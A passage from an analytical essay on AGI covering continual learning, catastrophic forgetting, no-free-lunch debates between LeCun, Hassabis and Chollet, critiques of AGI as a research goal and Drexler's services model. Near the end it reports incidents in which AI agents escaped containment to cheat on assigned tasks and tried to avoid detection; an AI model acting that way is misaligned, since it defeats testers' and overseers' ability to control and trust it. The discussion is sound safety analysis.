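**R9** does not seem to be fully met, because users set Astra's reasoning effort, anywhere from none to maximum. An agent with the knowledge to manage its own deliberation would choose the amount itself. More deliberation is not always better, as Astra's uneven ARC scores showed. Very long deliberation is also a problem, because a model can hold only so much text at once and depends on the harness to shorten or store the record.

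**R10** is too vague to say clearly whether the models meet it. Models learn from instructions, examples and their own mistakes within a single session. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) describes a harder case, in which a flying robot's expertise works well until a spider's web tangles a rotor, a large bird attacks, or fog hides the ground. A flexible agent would notice each time that its expertise was out of date, and adapt quickly enough to finish its mission. The rules of the ARC games are unfamiliar at first but then stay fixed, so the games don't test whether a player can give up knowledge that used to be right.

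The remaining requirement is **R11**, incremental learning during use. Current systems differ most in this respect from what Laird and Wray described, and the problem is usually called continual learning.

### What changes when a model learns

Suppose a company uses a model in its accounts department, and someone tells it that invoices from a certain supplier always need a second signature. The lesson could end up in three places.

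A rule that the model reads could stay in its context, the text it is currently working from. Reading the rule changes the temporary numbers the model computes from that text but not its weights, so the model follows the rule for the rest of the session and loses it when the session ends.

The model could also write the rule in a file. The weights still don't change, but the harness can put the note back into the context the next day. This takes few resources, and anyone can read and correct the file. But an agent that writes 500 words of notes each working day has about 125,000 words after 250 days, and reading them all before each task soon becomes impractical. It must either summarise the notes or search them. Summaries lose details, and Arbisoft's *Are We Really Entering the AGI Era With GPT-6 Astra?* gives examples from programming, such as why the first attempt at a repair failed or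 which tests have already run. OpenAI's coding agent now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier messages, but searching works only if something prompts the model to do it.

The developers could instead retrain the model on examples of the rule, which would change its weights. The model would then request the second signature without a reminder, as an experienced clerk does. But everyone who uses the model shares the same weights, so a company's private rule shouldn't be trained into them unless the company has its own copy. Retraining a model for one task can also make it worse at others.

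### Why new training erases old skills

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989. They taught a small neural network to add one to a number, then taught it to add two, and found that it rapidly lost the ability to add one.

A network with two weights is enough to show why. It multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. It has learned an old task, in which the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. In the new task, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3.

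| Training | *a* | *b* | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| On the new task only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| On both tasks | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The network can represent both skills, as the last row shows. But in the new example the second input is 0, so *b* has no effect on the error and training does not change it. Training instead raises *a* to 3, which makes the old answer wrong. The new data contain no information about what the network needs to preserve.

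The oldest remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples in with the new. Large companies can do this because they keep their training data, but it makes each update take more computation. Researchers have looked for methods that need less. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a large bank of memory slots. For each new fact, they changed only the slots that the fact used much more than ordinary text did. They then measured how far the model's score dropped on questions it could answer before.

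| How the model learned the new facts | Drop in the score on old questions |
|---|---|
| Changing all the weights | 89% |
| Training a small add-on (LoRA) | 71% |
| Changing a few memory slots | 11% |

The model learned the new facts equally well each time, so learning doesn't have to cause as much forgetting as the first two rows show. But these were isolated facts, which are easier to keep separate than skills.

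The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning erased less of what a model could already do than training it to copy correct answers, even when both taught the new task equally well. Many settings of the weights will solve a new task. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to settle on a solution close to the original weights, while copying someone else's answers can move the weights much further.

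*Self-Adapting Language Models*, by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), describes the model that comes closest to studying. Given a passage, the model writes out its implications in its own words and trains on what it has written. In practice runs, it is rewarded when the updated version answers questions better without seeing the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training on its own notes. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

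Each of these methods reduces one part of the problem. To meet R11 in full, an agent would have to keep learning both skills and facts for years, without anyone choosing what it studies.

### Do written notes count as learning?

Brockman told Stratechery that if a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, it hardly matters whether its memory sits in the weights, in a scratchpad or somewhere else. He also thought it remarkable how much models could do with written notes, since two years earlier people in the field would have said that models needed extremely long contexts instead.

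In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so we should say that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. A model whose harness reliably returns the right note is in much the same position. On this view, the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing memories applies to the model without such a harness.

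Notes are worse at storing skills. A violinist can't pass on ten years of practice in a notebook, and a doctor who recognises a rare rash at a glance may be unable to say how. It isn't clear how much this matters for a model, because a note can also be a program. The maze solver that Astra wrote is a skill in written form, and another copy of Astra could run it at once. Notes seem least able to change how a model sees things. If it keeps misreading a certain kind of diagram, a reminder to be careful may help a little, but the misreading comes from the weights, which notes don't change.

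Notes count as learning under any criterion based on whether experience improves later behaviour, such as Wang's definition or Nilsson's call for educable systems. They are not enough for a criterion that requires every kind of learning. One could measure the difference by giving an agent a job for six months and comparing its performance each week with that of a fresh copy that gets no notes. If the gap keeps growing, and also appears on related tasks that the notes don't mention, the agent is learning cumulatively. If the gap levels off once the notes fill up, they were mostly reminders. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that designers should model such agents on established theories of human thought, which would at least make their notes better organised.

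### Learning from experience

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton think the field should make continual learning its main focus. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that progress from human data will run out, because a system that imitates people can't easily discover what people don't know. They want agents to learn mostly by acting in the world and observing the results.

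Such an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations. Silver and Sutton's example is a health assistant, connected to a wearable device, that tracks someone's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjusts its advice as it sees the effects. The agent would act through sensors and software as well as words, and would plan by predicting the consequences of its actions. It might come to reason in ways that don't resemble human language.

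The system's rewards would also come from the effects of its outputs in the world. Today a person often judges a model's answer before anyone has tried it, so the model learns to give answers that look good to that person. The reward for a cake recipe could instead come from people who have eaten the cake. If a user asks to get fitter, the system could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and change the combination when the user reports being exhausted.

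Their main example of success is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated some 100 million more by attempting proofs and testing them with a proof checker. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because the checker is fast and never wrong. With a health assistant, it may take months to learn whether the advice worked, and the same person can't try a million different diets. A reward based on walking and sleep can also be wrong, since someone can do more of both while getting seriously ill.

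In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton went further and called language models a poor place to start. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say next but get no feedback from the world when they are wrong, so they have no goal and no ground truth. The models of 2026 are evidence against this view. Astra's developers trained it first on human text and then with reinforcement learning, and it explores unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. Human text seems to have been a very good place to start, at least for an agent that works with information. But the models' reinforcement learning mostly stops when developers release them. Brockman names Alan Turing's proposal to build a "child machine" and teach it with rewards and punishments as an early inspiration, so OpenAI's approach and Sutton's both go back to Turing's idea. They differ over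 whether a system should keep learning after release.

Sutton's own design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), starts with almost no built-in content. The agent looks for features of its experience that seem worth noticing, such as a door being open. It turns each promising feature into a small goal and practises until it can achieve that goal reliably. It then learns what usually happens when it does so, and plans with these larger steps instead of single movements. Acting on the plans gives the agent new experience, in which it finds new features, and the cycle continues for as long as the agent exists.

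OaK needs a network that can learn for years without forgetting what it has learned or losing the ability to learn more. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, until they did no better than a much simpler model. Resetting a few little-used units at a time kept the networks able to learn. Sutton thinks OaK requires reliable continual learning in deep networks and doesn't yet have it, whereas the makers of language models can use a file of notes instead for now.

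## Whether any intelligence is general

The designers of Soar, OpenCog and OaK disagree about how to build a general system, but they all assume that one is possible. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this assumption is confused. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS", because the term refers to human intelligence, which only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public quarrel that followed with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun's complaint was not new; according to Columbia Engineering, he hates the term AGI and prefers "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

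Chollet has made a similar case, and so have Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. No method beats all others on every possible problem.
2. Human abilities evolved to solve a small set of problems.
3. Human intelligence is therefore specialised.
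4. People are the usual model of general intelligence, so "general" doesn't name anything absolute.

### No free lunch

The mathematics behind the first premise is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Suppose somebody has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty, and a learner has to guess whether the other two are.

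One learner expects the pattern to continue and guesses that neither is tasty. A contrary learner guesses that both are. If the four possible answers are equally likely, they do equally well:

| The truth about the two untried kinds | Pattern-follower's correct guesses | Contrary learner's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
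| Both are tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other learner would also average one out of two, the same as tossing a coin, because whatever it guesses will be completely right in one case, half right in two and completely wrong in one.

The problem is the assumption that the four answers are equally likely. It means that you can learn nothing about the seventh bowl from six bad ones, and more bowls wouldn't help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. Suppose instead that there is a 70% chance that neither kind is tasty and a 10% chance of each of the other answers. The pattern-follower then averages 1.6 correct guesses and the contrary learner 0.4.

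Chollet came to accept this point. In a 2017 essay he used the theorem to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist. By 2019 he was noting that the theorem concerns a uniform distribution over problems, and that the problems in our universe aren't distributed that way.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing methods and never meant to recommend it. He argues persuasively that rejecting this distribution isn't enough to dismiss the theorem. Knowing that some problems are more common than others doesn't tell you which method suits them, because the contrary learner might do better on the common ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives simple hypotheses more weight, and Wolpert answers that this just assumes a particular distribution.

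Wolpert is right that mathematics alone can't favour the pattern-follower. But this is David Hume's problem of induction, which applies just as much to physics and medicine, so it gives no special reason to doubt that a machine could be general. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that if Wolpert's theorem did rule out general learning, it would contradict our experience, since people do learn many different things.

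Some direct evidence about real problems also comes from *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which shows that real data sets compress a great deal, whereas at most about one random string of bits in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as images and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The networks still learned the correct labels more readily than random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple sequences of numbers, and so did similar untrained models.

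This suggests that problems from very different fields share a kind of simplicity, and that one learner biased towards simple solutions can handle many of them. However, people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. LeCun makes a related point about a box of gas. We describe it with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and call the rest heat, but the molecules may be moving in a highly structured way that we aren't built to notice.

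Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker version of the theorem that doesn't assume the uniform distribution. Any learner that draws conclusions from data by a fixed rule does badly in some situation where another learner does well. So the first premise is true, but it excludes only a learner that does well in every situation where some learner could.

Even the original theorem allows some learners to be more general than others. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) plots each learner's performance as a curve over all possible situations. The theorem implies that the area under every curve is the same, but one learner can do modestly well in many situations while another does very well in only a few.

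### Degrees of generality

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by ranking methods for predicting a series of coin flips. The narrowest always gives heads a 73% chance. A broader one is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads as

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives heads a chance of 5/6. A person is broader still, because people can notice a pattern in the order of the flips as well as the proportion of heads.

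| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "73%" | Right from the start | Far off forever | Misses the pattern |
| Laplace's rule | Learns the rate | Learns the rate | Learns only that a third are heads |
| A person | Learns roughly | Learns roughly | Predicts every flip |

The specialist still predicts its own coin best, but after a couple of hundred flips its advantage is small. None of the three predictors can beat chance on a perfectly fair coin, which is no reason to call them equally general. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his ranking depends on the world having patterns, but predictors are only useful in such a world anyway.

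### The longest route

The theorem applies equally to every learner, so the claim that people are specialised needs separate evidence. Chollet's evidence comes from tasks that people find surprisingly hard. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map. When there aren't many points, people find nearly the best route, and the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. But when researchers asked for the *longest* route, people did worse than the crude rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited point.

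Finding the shortest route and finding the longest are the same task for a program that works from a table of distances. The program can subtract every distance from 10, for example, so that 3 becomes 7 and 8 becomes 2. Because all complete routes have the same number of legs, the longest route in the old table is the shortest in the new one. But the new distances may not correspond to any map that a person could look at. People therefore seem to find short routes by eye rather than by a general search method.

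Chollet finds the same pattern in spatial problems. People are excellent at navigating and packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and almost unable to do either in four or more. They also can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or plan well more than a few years ahead.

This is good evidence that human perception and working memory are specialised, but weaker evidence that human intelligence as a whole is. Most adults can multiply ten-digit numbers with a pencil, and anyone could follow the farthest-point rule after hearing it once. Mathematicians prove theorems about spaces with any number of dimensions, though they can't picture these spaces any better than other people can. Chollet grants that tools and cooperation make people more general, but calls the improvement incremental, which seems to understate it, at least for geometry.

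### Fit for what?

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. If you tested many people at sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, the results would all be correlated, and you could extract a general factor of fitness much like the g factor from IQ tests. It wouldn't follow that a very fit person could handle any physical task. Human bodies can't survive on the surface of Venus, or in nearly all of the rest of the universe.

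Human bodies evolved for running on the East African savanna, but they can also climb Everest and play basketball. Chollet thinks this is because evolution favours adaptability, and that the same is true of minds. He concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to a chosen scope of tasks, and he calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for it in an absolute sense.

The comparison weakens the argument, perhaps more than Chollet intends, because it separates what an ability evolved for from what it can do. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two predictors of coin flips. One always gives heads a 73% chance. The other uses Laplace's rule but starts with counts of 72 heads and 26 tails, so its first prediction is also 73%. After 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the first still gives 73%, while the second is down to 13% and falling. Evolution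 probably left us with both kinds of bias, some fixed and some that experience can correct.

Chollet regards innate assumptions as the source of people's ability to generalise. A learner with none would treat every answer as equally likely and have no basis for choosing one.

### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun thinks we can't see how narrow our intelligence is. In a clip from an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and reconnecting them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mainly connects neighbouring points and the rewiring would scatter them.

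He also counts the ways of sorting a million on-or-off signals into two classes. Three signals, as with the oatmeal, give 2³ = 8 possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. A million signals give 2^1,000,000 inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to label them. (LeCun's figure in the interview, 2^1,000,000, is only the number of inputs.) A brain can compute a vanishingly small share of these labellings.

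The scrambled nerve is a good example of a built-in limit, if LeCun is right about what would happen. The counting argument proves much less than it seems to, because nearly all of those labellings are patternless lists that no physical machine could store. By that argument, every possible machine would be "ridiculously specialized", in LeCun's phrase, and Deep Blue would be no more specialized than a person.

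Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and today's large AI models are both approximately general in this sense.

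The distinction is good, but Hassabis draws it in a way that sets the bar for generality too low, because an exhaustive searcher would also qualify. Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably reply that people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, whatever they could do in theory.

The two also argued about chess. LeCun said that people "suck" at it because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and ask whether even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good at chess. Compared with a computer he isn't, but both arguments are about how well people play, not how many things they can learn to do.

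Hassabis's best argument is his reply to the chess example. He finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This challenges the inference that a brain that evolved for a few problems must be specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that these achievements impress us only because we judge them by human standards, and they do accuse their opponents of defining generality in human terms and then finding people general. But we can compare species without this circular reasoning, as Yudkowsky does when he notes that people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon.

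LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less about the AI of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both said current language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called them "nowhere near" it.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal. They ask that a definition be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find that the popular ones fail:

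| Definition of intelligence or AGI | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Not consistent, because people aren't general |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Not consistent, because Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
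| OpenAI: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The charge of inconsistency is mostly a dispute over the word "general". Few people see a contradiction in calling a doctor a general practitioner when she can't do heart surgery. The objection to OpenAI's definition is fair, but the objection to Legg and Hutter assumes that their scale requires a perfect score. A scale can rank agents even if none of them reaches the top.

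Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to outperform people at anything people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. To build it, they favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and plan using a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen. They want these models to predict a compact summary of a situation rather than every pixel, but they don't insist on any one architecture.

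Learning speed can be measured, but the measure needs more terms than Goldfeder and colleagues give it. A system that already knows Spanish will learn Portuguese quickly, which is why Chollet's measure accounts for prior knowledge. The comparison also depends on which tasks are timed and how they are weighted. If one system learns cooking in an hour and accounting in ten, and another does the reverse, which is faster depends on the relative importance of cooking and accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the non-human tasks to those with "utility", but acknowledge that they haven't defined it.

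Their case for specialisation starts from finite energy. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero. They point to species and companies that do well by fitting a niche, and to "negative transfer", where training on one task makes a network worse at another. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, succeeded by concentrating on one problem. They would not ask the same AI to predict protein shapes and fold laundry. They accept Sutton's bitter lesson, since a system can specialise in proteins without its designers building in much knowledge of them.

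The energy argument works only if the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 30 units of effort to learn, and 20 of those units go to skills that all ten share, such as reading or arithmetic. Ten specialists need 300 units in total, while one generalist needs 20 + 10 × 10 = 120. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure, and Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest that many tasks do. A specialist may still do best at its own task, because it can devote all its resources to it.

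SAI is nonetheless a very general target. A system that could learn to beat people at anything they do would satisfy nearly every definition in the table and have a wider range than any human being. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the name AGI and the idea that one undivided system must do everything.

### Which goals the argument reaches

The no-free-lunch argument succeeds against anyone who wants a system that is best at every problem, or who thinks the human mind already is one. Very few designers want such a system. Universal intelligence comes closest to that goal, but it gives simple environments more weight rather than weighting all environments equally. Wolpert's objection still applies to it, because someone has to choose the weights.

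Most other designers, including Nilsson, Wang, and Laird and Wray, ask for relative generality. Their criteria don't require people to be good at finding the longest route, or a learner to also work in a universe without patterns.

Relative generality is easy to judge when one system's range of tasks contains the other's. A person is more general than Deep Blue, for example, because a person can learn chess and much else. The comparison is harder when neither range contains the other. If one machine can learn any language but no manual skill, and another can learn any manual skill but no language, neither is more general until someone decides how much each set of tasks should count.

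## Whether generality is a good thing to aim at

A goal can make sense and still be a poor one for a field to organise itself around. Some critics of AGI think the goal is too vague to guide anyone, while others think companies may well reach it and that reaching it would be dangerous. Both groups argue against people who expect one general system to be worth more than any number of narrow ones.

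### What supporters expect

When Goertzel and Pennachin gave the field its name, they quoted Minsky's complaint that AI had produced only "dumb specialists in small domains". With only specialists, people still have to solve any problem that falls outside all the specialists' domains or requires combining two of them in a way nobody planned.

AI companies make a more ambitious case. OpenAI's charter promises AGI that benefits all of humanity, and DeepMind's founders spoke of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Their case assumes that many problems persist because nobody can work out the answer, and that one system could tackle all of them, including problems nobody has noticed yet. If both assumptions hold, it makes sense to build that system first.

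Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, objects that war, hunger and climate change don't persist simply for lack of intelligence, and that solving them takes collaboration on an enormous scale. The objection is right about hunger, since the world already grows enough food. It is less convincing for Alzheimer's disease, which doctors can't cure because nobody knows how. Many problems are like Alzheimer's, so a general problem-solver would be very valuable. Better objections are that pursuing generality does harm, or that there is a safer route to the same benefits.

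### A north star that nobody has defined

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI is a bad choice for a whole field's single guiding goal. They describe six traps that predate the present excitement about AGI, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | Journalists repeat claims about AGI as if everyone agreed on what it is |
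| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals lead to claims nobody can refute | Researchers call a model's ability to link objects with a scene "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice of values as a technical matter | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide the goal | Labs chase top benchmark scores for money and reputation |
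| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Papers praise generality without saying which kind |
| Normalised exclusion | A few people choose goals that affect everyone | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits |

"Generality debt" is a play on "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. For example, a hospital might buy a general model for whatever its doctors may need, without deciding whether it must recognise rare diseases or understand patients who speak little English. The hospital then learns whether the model can do these things only when such a patient arrives. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identify eight meanings that researchers have given to generality, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data, and performance that people find surprising.

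The universal intelligence example is a good one, because the choice of reference machine is a judgement about what matters, even though the measure looks purely mathematical.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them by many methods, and let more disciplines and affected communities help choose. They would also spread computing power more evenly among approaches. They have a good historical argument for this. A field that backs only the fashionable approach can easily miss the one that works, as when most researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules.

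Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the reply that the goal only needs a better definition. They give DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* as an example of careful work and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They would still drop the goal, for three reasons. People usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, and a pluralist doesn't want that. The word is tied to so many hopes and fears that no definition will separate it from them. And technology should aim to benefit people, which researchers easily forget when they are pursuing intelligence.

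The point about the word "AGI" has held up well. When company leaders announced AGI in September 2026, they named no definition, although researchers had offered many. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly show that the traps exist, not how much talk of AGI contributes to them, and people chase benchmark scores in speech recognition too. For anyone who still wants a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is vaguer than most definitions of AGI.

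The argument also has little force against a team that states its criterion. Chollet's criterion was specific enough to build tests on, and models later beat those tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of ARC, because they think it became another score to maximise. For many years the name AGI also covered projects as different as NARS and OpenCog, so a shared name doesn't have to mean a single approach.

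### Testing a system with no stated job

Jaiswal was summarising a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who make a more practical objection. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

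The same paper traces the ambition to build AGI back to the eugenics movement, through a group of ideologies for which it coins the acronym TESCREAL. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The ambition's origins don't affect whether engineers can test the result.

Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices work from a written specification. As *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* explains, they verify that the software matches the specification, and validate that the specification matches what the world requires. The post gives the example of someone who wants to use a single AGI, as intelligent as the most capable people, to make $250 billion. It is hard to see what the specification would contain, since Jeff Bezos couldn't have listed in 1994 the decisions that building Amazon would involve, let alone the right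 answer to each.

The natural reply is that we don't test other general-purpose technologies for every purpose either. Engineers test one electric motor in a lift and another in a food mixer, but nobody certifies the electric motor as safe in general. A commenter on the same post compares this with vehicle safety, which doesn't have to cover every effect of cars on society, and suggests aiming for very high reliability, such as a 99.99% success rate, on much narrower tasks.

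Such a figure is demanding but achievable. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive successes. For some office tasks, a computer can run that many attempts overnight. Testing a thousand different uses would take 30 million attempts, which is expensive but possible where a program can check the results.

Testing use by use works for the motor because it can't leave the lift. It is less reliable for a general agent, which can sometimes act outside its assigned task. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. A tester who has seen an agent process thirty thousand invoices successfully still knows little about what it will do once it has found a way out of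 the accounts system.

A further problem is that test results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test, and a system that met Laird and Wray's requirement for continual learning would be somewhat different a month later. Gebru and Torres are therefore right about a general agent with wide access and lasting learning, but much less so about a model with fixed weights that a company uses for one job, behind barriers that were also tested.

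### Many services instead of one agent

Another argument is that people could get everything they want from AGI without building one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that we value AI systems for what they do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability. People will keep wanting new services, but developing them is itself a service that AI can increasingly perform. A complete set of such services would be as general as any AGI. Drexler concludes that there is no compelling reason to take the greater risk of building a single agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

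Drexler's services can have broad knowledge outside their jobs. A translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering to translate well, but its task is only to take in text and produce a translation, and it ends there. Making the system better at this task concentrates its computing on translation and does not encourage planning for anything else.

Separating development from use also makes the system easier to control. Developers can test each component before release, limit what information it gets, and restore an earlier version. They can also have independently built systems check one another's work. Most of these options are unavailable when a single agent contains both the development process and the product.

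The best reply came four years later, after language models had changed the economics. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that agrees with much of the report, points out that training a separate model for each task is very wasteful. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a company can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. The first task costs the same either way. Ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate models and about $1 trillion with the general one.

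The post still predicts some specialisation, because a small specialised model is cheaper to run. A company might shrink its translation model as far as quality allows but leave an AI chief executive as general as possible. The post also predicts that only a few firms will be able to afford the general models, and that a flaw in one of them may turn up in thousands of services built on it. Both consequences are missing from Drexler's report.

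Generality also helps when parts of a problem affect each other. Someone moving abroad may need a translator, a tax adviser and an estate agent, but where they live affects their tax, which affects what rent they can afford. Drexler would add a service that coordinates the others. But that coordinator has to understand all the subjects involved to divide up any request sensibly, so it begins to look like the general system it was meant to replace. Drexler concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thinks so many people want to build AGI that somebody probably will unless they are actively prevented.

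Despite the cost argument, today's models fit Drexler's picture quite well in one respect. Developers train them, test them and release them with fixed weights, so development and use are still largely separate. In a later post on *Reframing Superintelligence* and language models, he still held that general intelligence can be a property of a flexible system of services. Continual learning in the weights, which many AGI researchers regard as the main thing still missing, would go against his advice.

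### AlphaFold and the AI scientist

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, credits AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. AlphaFold also meets Gebru and Torres's criteria, because its purpose is clear and scientists can check its predictions against structures measured in the laboratory. But it doesn't decide which proteins are worth studying or recognize when a new result makes a planned experiment pointless.

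General models have started to do scientific work. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, reviews "AI scientists" that generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse data. Laboratories have confirmed several of their findings, but the evidence that these systems can complete the full cycle of forming a hypothesis, getting an experimental result and revising the hypothesis is still often anecdotal. ARIA, the British research funder, has been experimenting with such systems, some of them connected to automated laboratories, and reports only "early shoots" so far in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026).

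General models have got much further in mathematics than in biology, and OpenAI's have settled mathematical problems that were open for decades. Zitnik attributes this to how easily answers can be checked. A program can check a candidate answer in mathematics almost at once and at almost no cost, so a system can try huge numbers of them. A biological experiment is slow and expensive, and its result may settle only part of the question.

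A specialised system does best when the task stays the same and scientists have plenty of measured examples to learn from, while a general one is more useful when each task depends on the result of the last. The two are also easy to combine, since an AI scientist can call AlphaFold as a tool. A human scientist could do that too, and Zitnik would have people choose the experiments while the AI tracks how each result bears on each hypothesis. AlphaFold therefore doesn't show that narrow systems are enough, because a person or another machine still has to do the rest of the research.

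The history also does not show that researchers must aim at what they hope to achieve. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in a paper about translation. DeepMind set out to build AGI and made AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. These cases support Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to pursue many specific goals, but they also suggest that an AGI company can be a good place to pursue a specific goal.

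### When generality meets autonomy

The physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to AGI because of what it could do. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks one of the three can still be what he calls Tool AI. For example, AlphaFold is extremely capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a chatbot that only answers questions can be general and capable without acting on its own.

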